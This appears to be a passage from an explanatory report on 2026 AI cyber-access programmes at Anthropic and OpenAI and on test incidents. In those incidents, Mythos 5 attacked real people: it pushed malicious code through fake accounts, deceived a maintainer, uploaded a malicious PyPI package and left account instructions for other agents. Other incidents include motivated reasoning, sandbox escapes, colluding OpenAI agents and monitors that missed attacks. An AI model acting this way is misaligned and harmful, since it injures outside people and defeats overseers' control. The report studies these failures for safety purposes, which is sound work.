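The August announcement also included the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund. It pays in credits for using Claude and not in cash. Organisations that help open-source maintainers can get grants for three kinds of work:

- patching current flaws in widely used projects
- automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy
- redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work

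Anthropic began with a few large pilot grants. Credits are a natural way to pay for more scanning, but maintainers were already short of people to check reports and write fixes. The fund will relieve that shortage only if the grants produce patches that maintainers can accept with little work. Anthropic's publicly announced $4 million in donations from April is more flexible, because a foundation can spend money on staff.

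In October, Anthropic (2026) added the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. The company acknowledged that Glasswing's discoveries had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

### Three levels of access since October

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and the original Cyber Verification Program into a new programme with three tiers. Every tier initially included Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 in November. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic loosens the hacking filters on these models. The table lists the terms as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

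| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
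| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

A Mythos model can therefore now come with hacking filters. A researcher with Defense Access can prompt Mythos 5.2, but the filters should still block her requests for exploits. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The programme leaves the biology filters in place, and Anthropic warns that the hacking filters may still block some permitted work by mistake.

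By October, the restriction on Mythos also mattered less, because Anthropic's best hacking model was an Opus model. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* called Opus 5.5 "our most capable cyber model yet". With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 regained the lead in November with 76.3%. Until then, restricting access to Mythos 5.1 gave little protection unless the filters on the public Opus model also worked.

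Individuals who apply for Defense Access need a paid plan and government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use the model, so anyone who copies one can use it too. From 15 December, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

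Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. Staff need background checks and company-controlled devices, and the organisation has to restrict what its computers can connect to. A testing firm can prove its expertise with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. A freelancer who applies as an individual can't get this tier.

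For Specialized Access, an organisation must also show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that they need only Defense Access. Yet it is moving existing Glasswing members into the Specialized tier, and they need no new approval for current models. A water company that joined Glasswing in June may face fewer filters than a similar company that applies today. If each of the roughly 200 members filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access.

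The shop's programmer might get Defense Access if security is a regular part of her job. She could then use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a reported flaw is real. For work on a full attack chain, the shop could hire a testing firm, which would need Red Team Access and a separate approval for client work. Under that approval, the firm's staff use the model and give the shop only a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic has since begun accepting applications for defensive products, but so far only for those whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

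The new programme addresses some earlier complaints. Individuals can use a Mythos model, small testing firms have a defined way to get access, and customers of some outside coding tools can apply through those tools. But the rules still leave Anthropic a great deal of discretion. It considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and whether somebody could divert the model to another purpose. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but an honest security firm has little control over its country's laws.

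Members also accept monitoring, because Anthropic extends its data retention rule to every model in the programme, with much the same exemptions. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the deal as closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. This is fair, except that for most members Anthropic loosens the filters rather than removing them.

### How OpenAI's programme compares

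OpenAI offered broader access from the start. In April, when Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, OpenAI added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme so that more defenders could use its hacking-capable models after verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's more restrictive release. By June, OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries outside the United States and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

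In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from the leading models. The table compares the two companies' programmes in early December, using OpenAI's current terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Adults for Blue, organisations for Blue and Red |
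| What approval unlocks | Mythos 5.2 in every tier, with looser filters at each level | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol. Red: fewer refusals on the newest general models as well, and access to specialised hacking models |
| Who checks | Anthropic, joined by the US government for the top tier | OpenAI |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on access for individuals since April. A researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model with loosened filters, while one with only Daybreak Blue gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. OpenAI loosens those safeguards only for organisations with Red, and even they need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model it announced in November.

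How much help a defender gets depends on the filters as well as the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%. Blue therefore gave penetration testers almost no extra help, but OpenAI designed it for other work, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Anthropic's pages on its own programme give no equivalent figures, so outsiders cannot compare how far the two companies loosen their filters.

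Published scores also don't show which company's defenders have the stronger model. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on the hacking test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' scores come from different tasks.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, compared with the $135 million that Anthropic has pledged through Glasswing and its August fund. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply, but does not guarantee them funding or access to a model. Each company's credits pay for use of its own service.

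*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the US government approved the organisations that could use OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI's current terms for Blue and Red mention only its own review. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. For now, a defender whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns down can reapply or try the other company, but cannot appeal to an outside body.

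## What risks did the split leave in place?

Fable 5's filters stop strangers from hacking with Anthropic's model, but people can still hack with another company's model, and the filters offer no protection where Anthropic has lifted them for approved users.

### How long did the head start last?

GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on some hacking tasks within weeks, but Mythos Preview's lead on the hardest exploits lasted longer. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 was not far behind overall and did better on the Linux kernel. Cheng and colleagues reported that only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the V8 sandbox on ExploitBench.

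In May, Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Each model tried to steal money in a simulation of 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. However, the amount that Anthropic's models could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months, so a 75% lead equals about 17 days of progress. The true lead was probably larger, because Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in the test and had little room to score higher.

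The table shows how similar abilities reached the public after that.

| Public by | Model | Comparison | Barrier for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | Close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, far behind on ExploitBench | OpenAI's safeguards |
| September | Opus 5 | Level with Mythos 5.1 at crashing programs, about half as successful at Firefox exploits | Anthropic's filters |
| October | Opus 5.5 | Ahead of Mythos 5.1 on a test of hacking scenarios | Anthropic's filters |
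| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor | None that a user can't remove |

Unlike the other models, Kimi K3.1 Pro has publicly available weights, released by its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without classifiers, identity checks or records. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November, 30 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By the release date, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

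Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement Kimi K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made. That fits Anthropic's view that hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill. People who download the weights can also train the model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

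In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that Mythos-level models would take 6 to 12 months to arrive. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived slightly earlier than that, but one test score isn't enough to show that it can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

### Mythos 5's attack on a real software project

In July, UK AISI found that Mythos 5, with its hacking filters off, attacked people nobody had asked it to attack. Vetting customers can't remove this risk.

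UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a total of 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The models had to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people.

In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

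XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, opened an account, submitted malicious code and emailed the maintainer to press for approval.

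When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 posted comments from a fake account to make the code look safe. It described the problem as an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the code.

Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

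UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Their investigation found no real-world harm, a finding AISI (2026) repeated in October. But the institute had acknowledged in August that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the attacks from succeeding.

The test was partly at fault. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, which may have led Mythos 5 to try other routes. But it also went beyond the test's limits in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

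UK AISI pointed out that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested. That is reassuring about Fable 5, which has hacking filters, but less so about Mythos 5, because Anthropic had also lifted those filters for Project Glasswing members.

### An earlier attack that reached real systems

On 30 July, a few days before UK AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during one of the company's own tests. Anthropic published a fuller analysis on 9 September. The test's instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

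Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

The attack happened in a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, but the company disclosed it seven weeks after Mythos 5 went on sale. Anthropic acknowledged that it had received no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release checks.

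Anthropic first attributed the attack mostly to the faulty set-up, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought this explanation was too generous to the model. When its researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued its task recklessly.

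Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking classifiers would have blocked this attack and two others that Claude models had made during tests. An offline monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The filters that separate the two products therefore protect outsiders from the model's mistakes as well as from malicious customers, and Anthropic also removes the protection against mistakes when it lifts them.

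### Had Mythos 5 simply mistaken a real person for a simulated one?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was using just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

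With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every trial, including those with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials. This result is worrying, although people normally give such instructions in the original request, where a model might give them more weight.

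Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for deciding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

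Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task. They can't be sure, because they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. In its own October analysis, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

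### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
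| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 here, but how much better depends on the test. In Anthropic's replication of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack from partway through, Mythos 5.1 often continued it. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models in that replay that never did.

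As XenoSpectrum notes, Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement. Anthropic suggests better training may have helped. In September, it reported that extra alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

UK AISI can't rule out that newer models behave well because they suspect their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs on the 100 challenges, while newer Claude models raised it much more often. Better training may explain part of the improvement, but neither organisation can say how much of the improvement would remain in real work.

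The OpenAI result is also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to real people, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

Anthropic reported further progress when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) described the model as less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

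Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for this test, so the figures measure how often a model exploits an opening, not how often it breaks out of a properly secured environment or attacks a stranger. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company rated the incident as low severity. It also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because the model more often went along with instructions to state things it knew to be false.

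### Leaks from the trusted circle

Someone who takes over an approved user's account could get a Mythos model with few or no hacking filters. Semafor reported an unconfirmed suspicion about a group linked to China in June, but it concerned the bypass of Fable 5, not a stolen Mythos account.

In each failure that Anthropic and UK AISI have documented, people whom Anthropic trusted ran an unfiltered model with a route to the internet, either by mistake or on purpose. None of these failures involved theft. Background checks on UK AISI's staff would not have prevented the July attack.

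Such failures can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some runs with internet access, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents at several organisations had different causes but shared one failure. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defended UK AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that monitoring designed for the experiment should have been running from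 the start.

Both organisations have since tightened their rules. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access, and is introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. Partners must meet Anthropic's requirements before they run an unreleased model without filters against hacking.

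### Real attacks since June

The clearest evidence of AI models attacking real targets in this period comes from tests, where investigators can read what the model did at each step. The UK AISI incident is one example. In another, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In August, UK AISI saw no clear indication of conduct like Mythos 5's outside tests.

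It is much harder to show that criminals used AI. VulnCheck found attackers using two flaws that Anthropic is credited with discovering, but the attackers could have learned of them from a published patch or found them without an AI model.

A rise in total attacks in the second half of 2026 would also be ambiguous, because organisations disclosed many more serious flaws after April, and each disclosure can help attackers whether or not they use AI. To blame a particular model, investigators need records of how someone used it. Anthropic can search the traffic it retains for signs of an attack, but Moonshot has no such record when a criminal group runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers.
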